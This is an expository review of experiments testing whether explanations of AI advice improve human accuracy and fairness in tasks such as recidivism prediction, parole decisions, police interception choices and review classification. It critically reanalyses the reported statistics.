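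A program called anchor LIME produced the explanations. For each case, it looks for a short rule that settles the model's prediction whatever the other facts are. For example, the model might predict reoffending for anyone under 25 with more than three previous offences. Someone who sees that rule learns that the current charge made no difference to the prediction, but still has to judge whether it should have. The Dutch business rules had generated the recommendations themselves, whereas anchor LIME derived its rules from separate models that people can't read directly.

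On the census task, participants were more accurate with predictions than without them. Adding explanations made no significant difference (*p* = 0.28). On the recidivism task, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. Unaided participants were right 63.7% of the time, and the AI alone averaged 69.2%. Alufaisan and colleagues plot the averages for the other two groups but don't give the figures.

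The AI's lead of 5.5 points on recidivism left little room for improvement. A participant who followed the AI on a random half of the cases would gain less than three points, but the difference between two groups of this size is uncertain by nearly four points either way. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from the predictions or the explanations, though probably not one as large as the six points that explanations added in the meal experiment.

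Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot errors, but explanations did not significantly improve that ability. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions scored higher than the AI on the same cases. Thirteen of them were predicting recidivism, and of those, ten had seen only predictions and three had also seen explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues had expected more people to outscore the AI with explanations than without, but the numbers are too small to show that explanations did harm (*p* is about 0.07).

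They suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive. People in the meal experiment could see from the plate that the AI had misidentified the food, but a defendant's record doesn't show as clearly what that person will do next year.

### Explaining whether the advice is fair

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 online participants in the United States to grant or deny parole. Each participant made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The order of the three conditions varied. The chart showed how biased the system was against an ethnic group and how much each fact, such as the number of previous crimes, contributed to that bias.

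The chart's definition of fairness was based on positive predictive value, the share of people recommended for denial who would reoffend. Suppose the system recommends denying parole to 20 White and 20 Black candidates. If 15 of the White candidates would reoffend but only 10 of the Black candidates would, the values are 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. A Black candidate recommended for denial is then twice as likely as a White one to be someone who would not reoffend.

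A system can have the same positive predictive value for two groups but different false positive rates. Suppose each group has 100 parole candidates, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second would reoffend. The system recommends denying parole to 50 people in the first group, 35 of them correctly, and to 20 in the second, 14 of them correctly. Its positive predictive value is 70% in both groups. But it wrongly recommends denying parole to 30% of the people in the first group who would not reoffend (15 of 50), compared with 7.5% in the second (6 of 80).

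The dispute over COMPAS was about this difference. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be misclassified as higher risk. Critics replied that a given score predicted rearrest equally well for both groups. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that later work proved an imperfect system can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

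Fairness also differs from correctness because it is measured by comparing groups over many decisions. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would do well on it. Because a chart of the system's overall bias also describes many decisions together, it can't show whether the system's advice about a particular candidate is wrong.

The charts in this experiment did not describe the actual advice, because Daish and colleagues generated the bias figures at random. They made the recommendations wrong exactly half the time, equally often for each group. Participants could therefore see a chart showing strong bias beside unbiased advice, and anyone who tried to compensate would have introduced a bias of their own.

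### What happened to correctness

Accuracy hardly changed. Participants were right 60.2% of the time unaided, 59.4% with advice only and 59.8% with advice and charts.

Daish and colleagues also report that participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time with advice only and 56.6% with charts, a difference that chance could easily produce. Because the advice was right exactly half the time, these figures are enough to work out *r* and *c*, which the Dutch results left unknown. With advice only, participants were right in 68% of cases when the advice was right and 51% when it was wrong. With charts, the figures were 66% and 53%. Participants were right 60% of the time unaided, so right advice raised their accuracy about as much as wrong advice lowered it, and the charts changed this little.

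The participants' own positive predictive value did rise, from 45% unaided to 53% with advice and 63% with charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts helped people make more accurate decisions to deny parole. But this measure can rise because people deny parole less often. Take 100 candidates, half of whom would reoffend. A board that denies parole to 50 and is right about 30 of them has a positive predictive value of 60%, and decides 60 cases correctly. A more lenient board that denies parole to 30 and is right about 20 has a value of 67%, but it also decides 60 cases correctly, because it wrongly detains 10 fewer people and releases 10 more who would reoffend.

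The unaided figure of 45% is also suspiciously low. If half the candidates reoffend and 60% of decisions are right, the positive predictive value across all decisions must be at least about 56%. Averaging each participant's own percentage can give a lower figure, for example if participants who denied nobody parole were counted as zero. Participants are more likely to deny nobody when they decide only eight cases. Daish and colleagues do not report how they scored such participants.

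### Whether the decisions became fairer

Daish and colleagues measured fairness as the gap between each participant's results for men and women, and for Black and White candidates. They calculated both gaps for five measures, including accuracy and the share of candidates denied parole. Seven of the ten gaps differed significantly across the three conditions, and all ten were smallest with the charts.

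But participants made four times as many decisions with charts as unaided, and chance alone produces large accuracy gaps between small groups. An unaided participant judged only four Black and four White candidates, so getting three right in one group and two in the other produced a 25-point gap. The bottom row of the table gives the average gap expected from unbiased participants who have a 60% chance of being right about each candidate.

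| Average gap in accuracy (points) | Unaided, 8 decisions | Advice only, 16 decisions | Advice and chart, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Between Black and White candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Expected without any bias | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as nearly all of those observed, and the same decline from left to right. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) explain more generally that many common measures of the gaps between groups exaggerate them, especially when some groups are small. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort their results, but they give no figures from it.

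The charts may have made people fairer, but these gaps are not evidence that they did. A version with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would test this properly. Even in the published analysis, the improvement is clear only when compared with unaided decisions, and Daish and colleagues call the gain over advice alone marginal in their abstract.

### When fairness and correctness conflict

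In an experiment on small loans, explanations made participants' decisions more accurate but less equal between men and women. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 online participants predict whether applicants would repay on time. The AI predicted that 60% of the men would do so but only 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. Under American anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Participants who also saw a feature attribution were more accurate but accepted fewer women.

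This happened both when the AI used gender directly and when it used the applicant's university, where women's colleges were a proxy for gender. Participants who saw gender listed in the explanation were more likely to call the AI unfair, but they still accepted fewer women than participants who saw no explanation.

Between the first and second sets of ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the AI had failed the 80% test, and told some of them which colleges were linked with women. Participants who had explanations and learned both facts then accepted more women, but their accuracy fell by about 1%. Because the disclosures always came between the two sets, practice may account for part of the change. Participants with both explanations and disclosures were no fairer or more accurate than those who received neither.

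People who notice a possible bias in AI advice don't reliably make the right corrections. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who judged occupations from short biographies with AI advice. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted words relevant to the job. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, the added suspicion did not make their overrides more accurate.

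In the loan experiment, fairness conflicted with accuracy because of the data. Goyal and colleagues added invented genders to real loan records so that women had repaid on time less often, which meant that a participant who rated women lower was more often "correct". Daish and colleagues instead copied each criminal history across both sexes and both ethnic groups, so race and sex carried no information about the outcome and treating the groups alike did not reduce accuracy. Their experiment therefore could not show what people do when fairness reduces accuracy.

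### Rearrest as the right answer

Both criminal justice experiments scored participants against police and court records, which show whether someone was arrested again, but many offences never lead to an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states and found that arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence. For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in areas where more of the offenders were Black. For drug and traffic offences, earlier research suggests that minorities are more likely to be arrested. The records could therefore be biased in either direction.

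Such errors can make a perfect decision-maker look unfair. Suppose 50 people in each of two groups will reoffend, and a participant identifies exactly those 100. If police later arrest 40 from the first group and 25 from the second, the difference in arrests alone makes the participant's measured positive predictive value 80% for the first group and 50% for the second.

The COMPAS dataset also has faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had wrongly kept almost 1,000 rearrested people in its two-year file, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. That error matters little here because both experiments used equal numbers of people who were and were not rearrested. A harder problem is that, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes, the data do not clearly show who was detained before trial. People in jail have less opportunity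 to be arrested again.

Even a perfect record of reoffending would not be enough to decide who should get parole. A board might reasonably release someone likely to shoplift and refuse someone with a much smaller chance of killing, but the label that Daish and colleagues used counts any new offence the same.

### From online participants to a parole board

According to Barenstein, the "parole candidates" were actually defendants, most of whom completed the COMPAS questionnaire within a day of going to jail. COMPAS has a separate version for people who have spent longer in prison, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*.

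Participants saw a photograph and a few facts about each person, and decided alone. A parole board can discuss a case, and may have long reports, statements from victims and a chance to meet the candidate. Its members also answer for their decisions, which could make them more careful than participants paid by the hour online. It could also make them quicker to refuse parole, since the public hears about people who reoffend after release but seldom about people who were refused parole and would have been safe to release. The study can test whether people understand a chart (about 60% to 65% of the 48 participants read its main features correctly), but it is weak evidence of how a board would use it.

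The way researchers choose cases can also make lay people look more accurate. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier experiment in which lay people had predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. With nearly balanced cases and feedback after each answer, they again found similar accuracy, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. They then asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same score as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Participants reached 83% with feedback but only 60% without it, because they expected far too many rearrests even though the researchers had told them the true rate. Criminal justice officials rarely get such feedback, so parole boards are closer to the group without it.

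## Dutch police officers and civil servants given AI advice

Police officers have more professional judgement to weigh against an AI's advice than online participants do. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that 124 police officers in the Netherlands trusted AI advice less when it contradicted their own view of the case, and explaining the advice made no clear difference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) found that citizens and civil servants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The cases in both studies had no right answers, so the studies could measure which advice people followed but could not test whether they decided better.

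### Where to intercept a suspect

In May 2021, four local police departments forwarded an online survey to about 400 officers, and 124 of them completed at least one of its three cases: a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing. In each case the suspects had just fled, and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. Officers read that the system usually predicts escape routes better than a person does, but that they were free to ignore it.

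Selten and colleagues had interviewed police officers to find out which location would seem natural in each case. After an ATM robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to head for the motorway in a fast car, so advice to wait at the motorway entrance fitted their judgement and advice to wait elsewhere contradicted it. The recommendation came with or without an explanation, making four combinations. The researchers randomly assigned each officer one combination per case, and the officers completed 294 vignettes with advice.

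In the ATM case, the explanation for the motorway location was "because suspects of robberies often flee via the highway". The reason for the other location was that it would keep the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town. The full survey is in Selten's master's thesis on the same data, *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (2021). It shows that officers who were given explanations saw both reasons, whichever location the system recommended, followed by a statement that the system had used this information to choose.

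This explanation was weak because it gave a reason for each location but none for preferring one to the other. An officer who disagreed with the recommendation could therefore find support in the explanation itself. An explanation can also clash with an official's beliefs, as it did for some employment counsellors, but any officer would recognise the reasons given here. A rule that officers could check against the facts of the case might have had a different effect.

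### Trust and choices

After choosing a location, officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. The last column of the table comes from the choices reported in the thesis.

| Advice | Vignettes | Average trust | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits judgement, unexplained | 56 | 5.26 | 86% |
| Fits judgement, explained | 76 | 5.25 | 87% |
| Contradicts judgement, unexplained | 72 | 4.73 | 36% |
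| Contradicts judgement, explained | 90 | 4.98 | 33% |

Advice that contradicted officers' judgement lowered trust by 0.38 points (*p* = 0.003). Officers trusted unexplained advice an estimated 0.133 points less than explained advice (95% interval for the difference −0.400 to 0.134, *p* = 0.328). Explanations could therefore have raised trust by as much as 0.4 points, about a third of the standard deviation, or lowered it by a little over 0.1.

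The experiment shows that fit with prior knowledge matters, but it doesn't show that fit matters far more than explanation, as Selten and colleagues conclude it does. The upper end of the interval for explanation is as large as the estimated effect of fit, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two estimates (0.38 for fit and 0.13 for explanation).

Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it (coefficient 0.243, interval 0.006 to 0.480, *p* = 0.045). In the fitted model, the chance of following the advice rises from about 58% at a trust rating of 5 to 63% at a rating of 6, so even a 0.4-point gain in trust would raise it by only about two percentage points. Following the advice may also have raised the trust ratings, if officers rated the advice more highly to match the choice they had just made.

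The article leaves out a fifth group, which received no recommendation, because the researchers did not need it to test their hypotheses. This group provides the best available indication of what officers would have chosen by themselves, although they were told that the system considered the two escape routes equally likely. According to Selten's thesis, the group completed 67 vignettes and chose the expected location in 73% of them. The share rose to 86% with advice that matched the expected location and fell to 65% with advice that contradicted it. Only the rise was statistically significant. The thesis takes this as a sign that officers are more prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what they already believe) than to automation bias.

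The officers' choices are weak evidence for that. The shifts of 13 and 8 points are too imprecise to show that one is larger than the other. The burglary case also makes the comparison less clear, because officers without a recommendation split evenly between its two locations and so had no shared judgement for the advice to contradict. In the other two cases, 14% of officers without a recommendation chose the unexpected location, compared with 6% of those given fitting advice and 28% of those given contradicting advice.

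Where officers had a clear preference, advice against it swayed more of them than advice in its favour. The groups are small, and supporting advice could do little to raise a share that was already high. Still, the article's message to practitioners that AI does not overturn professional judgement is too strong, since contradicting advice seems to have changed some officers' minds.

Overall, explanations made little difference to officers' choices. Officers followed contradicting advice 36% of the time without an explanation and 33% with one, and the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from an 18-point fall to a 12-point rise. In the ATM and stabbing cases the fall was larger, from 34% to 23%, perhaps because the explanation reminded officers why they preferred the other location, but this could also be chance. By the thesis's estimate, the experiment was likely to detect an effect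 only if explanations changed at least 15% of officers' decisions, so it would probably have missed a gain like the six-point one in the meal experiment.

### Why the choices cannot be scored

The researchers invented the escapes, so there was no real suspect at either location. If the suspects had always taken the expected route, officers would have been right 73% of the time without a recommendation, 86% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice. If the suspects had always taken the other route, the same choices would have been right 27% of the time without a recommendation, 35% with correct advice and 14% with wrong advice.

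An officer who sticks to the expected location therefore seems to be a good safeguard in the first case and an obstacle in the second. Selten and colleagues argue that officers can correct faulty advice that conflicts with what they know, but will not correct errors that match their own biases. They also argue that officers may reject a fair system's advice because it seems wrong to them.

### An algorithm compared with human experts

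Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in which participants acted as members of a Dutch school board. The board had three new teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score and others that human consultants had. They told everyone that the score was 95% accurate.

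The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. If people defer to computers, they should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher more often when the score comes from an algorithm.

| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Score from algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
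| Study 1 (605 citizens) | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2 (904 citizens) | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3 (1,345 civil servants) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm and the human experts about equally often, but civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often (*p* = 0.006). In every group, more than three-quarters of participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. None of the studies varied explanations, and participants saw only the score, so the results cannot show whether explaining it would have changed their decisions.

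Automation bias was unlikely in this task, because the contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score and took seconds to read. An official with a backlog may have to open a file or phone someone to find such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI-generated if doing so took extra effort.

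Participants did not necessarily decide well by ignoring the score. If it really had been 95% accurate, dismissing the teacher with the lowest score might often have been the better choice. Participants may not have believed the accuracy figure, or they may have found a colleague's description more convincing than an unexplained number.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

The second study also tested whether participants were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. For some participants, the researchers changed the low-scoring teacher's Dutch surname to El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They analysed responses from the 792 participants of Dutch descent and repeated the comparison in the third study with 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

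| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 2, both | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Study 3, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Study 3, both | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens in the second study followed a low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The evidence for it is borderline. The *p*-value is 0.042 in a one-sided test, which can detect only an effect in the predicted direction, and 0.083 in the usual two-sided test. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded participants who had misread the task.

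Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the difference was only one percentage point. This contrast could be due to chance (*p* = 0.147), so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce this bias. But it also provides little evidence that people follow algorithms selectively, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret the combined result that way.

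They also cite US research that points towards selective following. Stevenson found that Kentucky judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for White defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. In Green and Chen's experiments, lay people relied more on an algorithm when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a White one.

Civil servants did the opposite of the citizens and were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name (*p* = 0.020). This held whether the score came from an algorithm or from human experts.

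### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' behaviour to a scandal that reached its height while the researchers were preparing the survey. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications that seemed to carry a high risk of fraud, and nationality was one of the criteria. Officials checked the flagged applications by hand and wrongly accused families of fraud. Many of these families were of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

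A parliamentary report in December 2020 called the scandal an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in mid-January 2021. The survey of civil servants opened on 2 February, and a third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

The timing makes the explanation plausible, and it also fits the answers of the 498 civil servants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms. They followed the algorithm 6.9% of the time and the human experts 8.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study did not randomly assign who knew about algorithms, and the people who knew may have differed in other ways.

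Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider two other explanations. Civil servants may be less prejudiced because of their training, or they may have wanted to appear unprejudiced to a survey panel linked to the government. The researchers think the scandal is a more likely explanation, but they cannot tell which of the three is right because they had not surveyed civil servants before the scandal. If it is the scandal, the caution may fade with time.

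### Confirmation bias or automation bias

An unbiased officer can have good reason to trust advice less when it contradicts their own judgment. Suppose an officer picks the right location 70% of the time and the system 80%, and their errors are independent. The system is then right about 90% of the time when the two agree, but only 63% of the time when they disagree.

That officer would still do better to follow the system, because 63% is more than half. The Dutch officers had heard that the system usually outperformed people, yet they followed advice that contradicted their own view only about a third of the time. This reluctance looks more like bias than the difference in trust does. But the officers had seen no proof of the system's accuracy, and in the ATM case they may have been almost certain about the motorway.

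The two biases can also occur in the same office. Confirmation bias occurs only when an official already has a view of the case, whereas automation bias is more likely when the official has no view and checking takes work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier experiments. Evidence of automation bias was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and many of the experiments that did find it used online workers with no stake in the task.

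Both Dutch teams warn that this could change if officials become more deferential after long use of a reliable system. The organisation's rules matter too. Selten and colleagues cite fieldwork in which Dutch police treated a crime prediction system as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from a similar one.

In the closest recent test, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After answering, the cadets received advice from an AI or a human analyst, without an explanation, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university.

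Cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the comparison group. They changed them more often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5%) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may help.

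But the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the other group, who were close to guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The other group also took part three years earlier, in 2022, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of military training.

Officials who check advice against their own expectations can catch some errors, but not those they share with the system. In the benefits scandal, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. An explanation that named nationality as a reason for flagging a family might have alerted some of those officials. That might not have been enough, since highlighting gender in the biography experiment did not make people's overrides more accurate.

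## An experiment in which people and AI were about equally accurate

In the meal experiment, the AI was far more accurate than unaided participants, so even a useless explanation would have raised their accuracy if it made them agree with the AI more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same kind of gap in earlier studies that reported better decisions with explanations, so they ran an experiment in which people and AI were about equally accurate. Participants working with the AI did better than either did alone. But explanations didn't detectably improve their results further when they could already see how confident the AI was.

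### The problem with a superior AI

Bansal and colleagues collected earlier experiments in which people did better with an AI that explained its advice. In every one, the AI alone did better still. These are four of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, first experiment | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, second experiment | 60.4% right | 86.3% right | 74.0% right |
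| Predicting income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In the first hotel review experiment, by Lai and Tan, blindly agreeing with the AI could have produced nearly the whole gain in accuracy. Someone who followed the AI on a random 65% of the reviews and decided the rest alone would have been right about 74% of the time. The AI was about 36 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, so blindly following it on another 10% of reviews would add 3.6 points. If the person is right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, the same increase adds only 0.2 points.

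Lai and Tan also tried colouring the words of a review at random. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, participants who saw the AI's prediction with random colouring were more accurate and accepted its advice more often than those who saw the prediction alone. Random colouring can't help anyone recognise a fake review, so if the difference in accuracy was real, it must have arisen because participants were more willing to follow the AI.

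### How the researchers matched people and AI

Bansal and colleagues chose three tasks that need no specialist knowledge. Two were judging whether beer reviews and book reviews were mostly positive or negative, and the third was answering multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In a pilot, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The researchers then picked 50 reviews of each kind on which their AI was 84% accurate (42 of 50), and 20 LSAT questions on which it was 65% accurate (13 of 20).

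The participants were 1,626 American workers on Mechanical Turk, with about 100 in each condition. For the reviews, they earned 50 cents for taking part, 5 cents for each correct answer, and a bonus of 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Because the AI was right only 84% of the time, nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. The average payment was $3.35 for 13 minutes' work. The law school questions paid 30 cents for each correct answer, with larger bonuses.

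One group worked unaided. Every other group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and one of these groups saw nothing else. The rest also saw explanations, which came in several versions:

- an explanation of the AI's preferred answer only;
- explanations of its top two answers, so that participants also saw the case for the alternative;
- an adaptive version, which explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not. For the reviews, the cut-off was a confidence of about 89%.

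For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction, a form of feature attribution. One further group saw the adaptive version with highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand. No program could produce reasonable explanations for the law school questions, so the researchers prepared them all by hand. They shortened a test preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers.

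Everyone who received advice also saw the confidence score, unlike in the Dutch immigration experiment, so the comparison isolates what an explanation adds to the score. But no group saw the recommendation alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether explanations help people who have no confidence score.

### What explanations added to a confidence score

On the beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Participants were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its preferred answer (*p* = 0.24). Based on the published averages and spreads, the effect of adding the explanation was between a loss of about 2.5 points and a gain of about half a point. This rules out a gain on this task as large as the six points in the meal experiment.

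People working with the AI were also more accurate than either people or the AI alone on the other two tasks. Compared with unaided accuracy, the recommendation and score raised accuracy by 20.1% on the law school questions, but by only 2.2% on the book reviews. None of the explanations made a significant difference on any task.

The book reviews left less room for improvement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that unaided participants were right on 88% of them. There were few reviews that people found hard but the AI got right, and the other two tasks had more such cases. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a useful partner, because partners who make the same mistakes can't correct each other.

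The confidence score was hard to improve on. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was more confident about and 18 of the other 25. A participant who accepted every recommendation in the more confident half, ignored the AI on the rest, and got 82% of those right would be right 89% of the time overall, which is what the beer group with the score achieved. Of the 90 participants whose comments mentioned using the score, 27% described a similar rule, naming a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI.

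An agency might not get such a helpful score. The AI's raw confidence was poorly matched to its accuracy and often exceeded 99%, so Bansal and colleagues adjusted the scores and chose reviews that covered a wide range of confidence. If a system gives nearly every case a score of 99%, officials can't use the score to pick out doubtful cases. An explanation might help more in that situation, but the experiment didn't test this.

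### Right advice and wrong advice

On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the preferred answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues plot these results but give few of the figures, and they report no significance tests for the split. The overall scores still limit what could have happened. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the formula for the accuracy of the pair becomes

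0.84*r* + 0.16*c*.

A one-point rise in *r* (accuracy when the AI is right) offsets a fall of just over five points in *c* (accuracy when the AI is wrong). On the law school questions, where the AI was wrong far more often, the same rise offsets a fall of less than two points.

A large change in *c* can therefore have little effect on the total. Suppose the beer group with only the confidence score had an *r* of 0.96 and a *c* of 0.52, and the group with explanations had an *r* of 0.97 and a *c* of 0.41. These invented figures reproduce the published totals of 89% and 88%. The explanations would have led participants to catch about a fifth fewer of the AI's errors, while the total would have dropped by only one percentage point.

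With book reviews, by contrast, participants who saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer did 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence score. If that means five percentage points, it adds 0.8 points to overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors on these reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the law school questions.

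*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzed the law school data and found that participants' performance suffered mainly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. They also followed it somewhat more often than they should have, but this did little harm. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from either mistake. Berger and colleagues also found no clear pattern of explanations helping people tell right advice from wrong, in data that included both sets of reviews, the hotel reviews, and skin cancer diagnoses by dermatologists.

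The adaptive explanations made participants disagree more often when the AI was unsure. But the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in its less confident half. If participants had rejected an extra tenth of those recommendations at random, they would have lost 1.8 correct answers and gained 0.7 on average. To improve their accuracy, they would have had to tell which of the recommendations were wrong.

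### Why an explanation persuades even when the advice is wrong

Explaining only the AI's preferred answer shows the reader only the evidence for that answer. If the AI wrongly calls a review positive, it highlights the most positive words. In one example, the AI called a negative book review positive with 62.7% confidence and highlighted an enthusiastic opening sentence. A reader who stopped there would miss the negative ending. Highlighting the most negative sentence too would give the reader a reason to keep reading. In the pilot, explaining both answers led to less overreliance than explaining one.

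The law school explanations had the same weakness to a greater degree. The researchers had written a plausible argument for every wrong answer, so participants read an equally fluent defence whether the AI was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people found a claim more believable after someone explained why it might be true.

Many participants didn't use the explanations to check the AI. Among those who mentioned using them, about three in ten on the review tasks said the highlights helped them read faster. Only 17% said they had used the explanations to judge the AI's reasoning, and only 2% said so on the law school questions. Reading faster helps an official with a backlog, but an official who reads only the highlighted words sees mostly the evidence that agrees with the AI.

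### Whether the explanations were the wrong kind

One reply is that highlighted words are a poor way to explain a judgement about a whole review. Fok and Weld, who both worked on the experiment, later made a broader version of this argument. Their paper, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A highlighted path does this for someone checking whether a maze has a way out. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the review. On this view, how faithfully an explanation describes the AI's reasoning hardly matters.

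The results with hand-picked highlights fit this argument. If the problem had been the software's poor choice of highlights, highlights chosen by a person should have helped. They made no significant difference on either kind of review (*p* = 0.19 and 0.43), although more participants found them useful. On the beer reviews, 53% said the hand-picked highlights helped them, compared with 38% for the AI's own.

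The argument is harder to apply to the law school questions. Participants can check a two-sentence argument against the passage, which looks like verification, yet Fok classes these explanations among those that don't allow it. Fok also puts the meal experiment in this class, even though participants could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the plate. If researchers decide whether an explanation was checkable after they know the results, they can make the theory fit almost any outcome. A fair test would require them to classify the explanations before seeing the results.

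### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that explanations also fail because people often barely look at them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict which Portuguese university students would drop out, supposedly so that a university could offer them help. For each of 15 students, the 283 people in the analysis made a judgment, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw which facts had influenced the prediction, shown as highlights in the student's record, a bar chart or a written text.

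In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer on purpose, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. Participants had little reason to read on, though, because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Those who decided quickly were also no less accurate than those who took longer.

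Participants spent about half as long on the advice when it matched their first answer as when it didn't, and after a match they changed their minds in only 0.68% of cases. Explanations therefore had a chance to affect decisions only when the person and the AI disagreed. An official who has made the same mistake as the AI will probably skim the explanation that might have revealed it.

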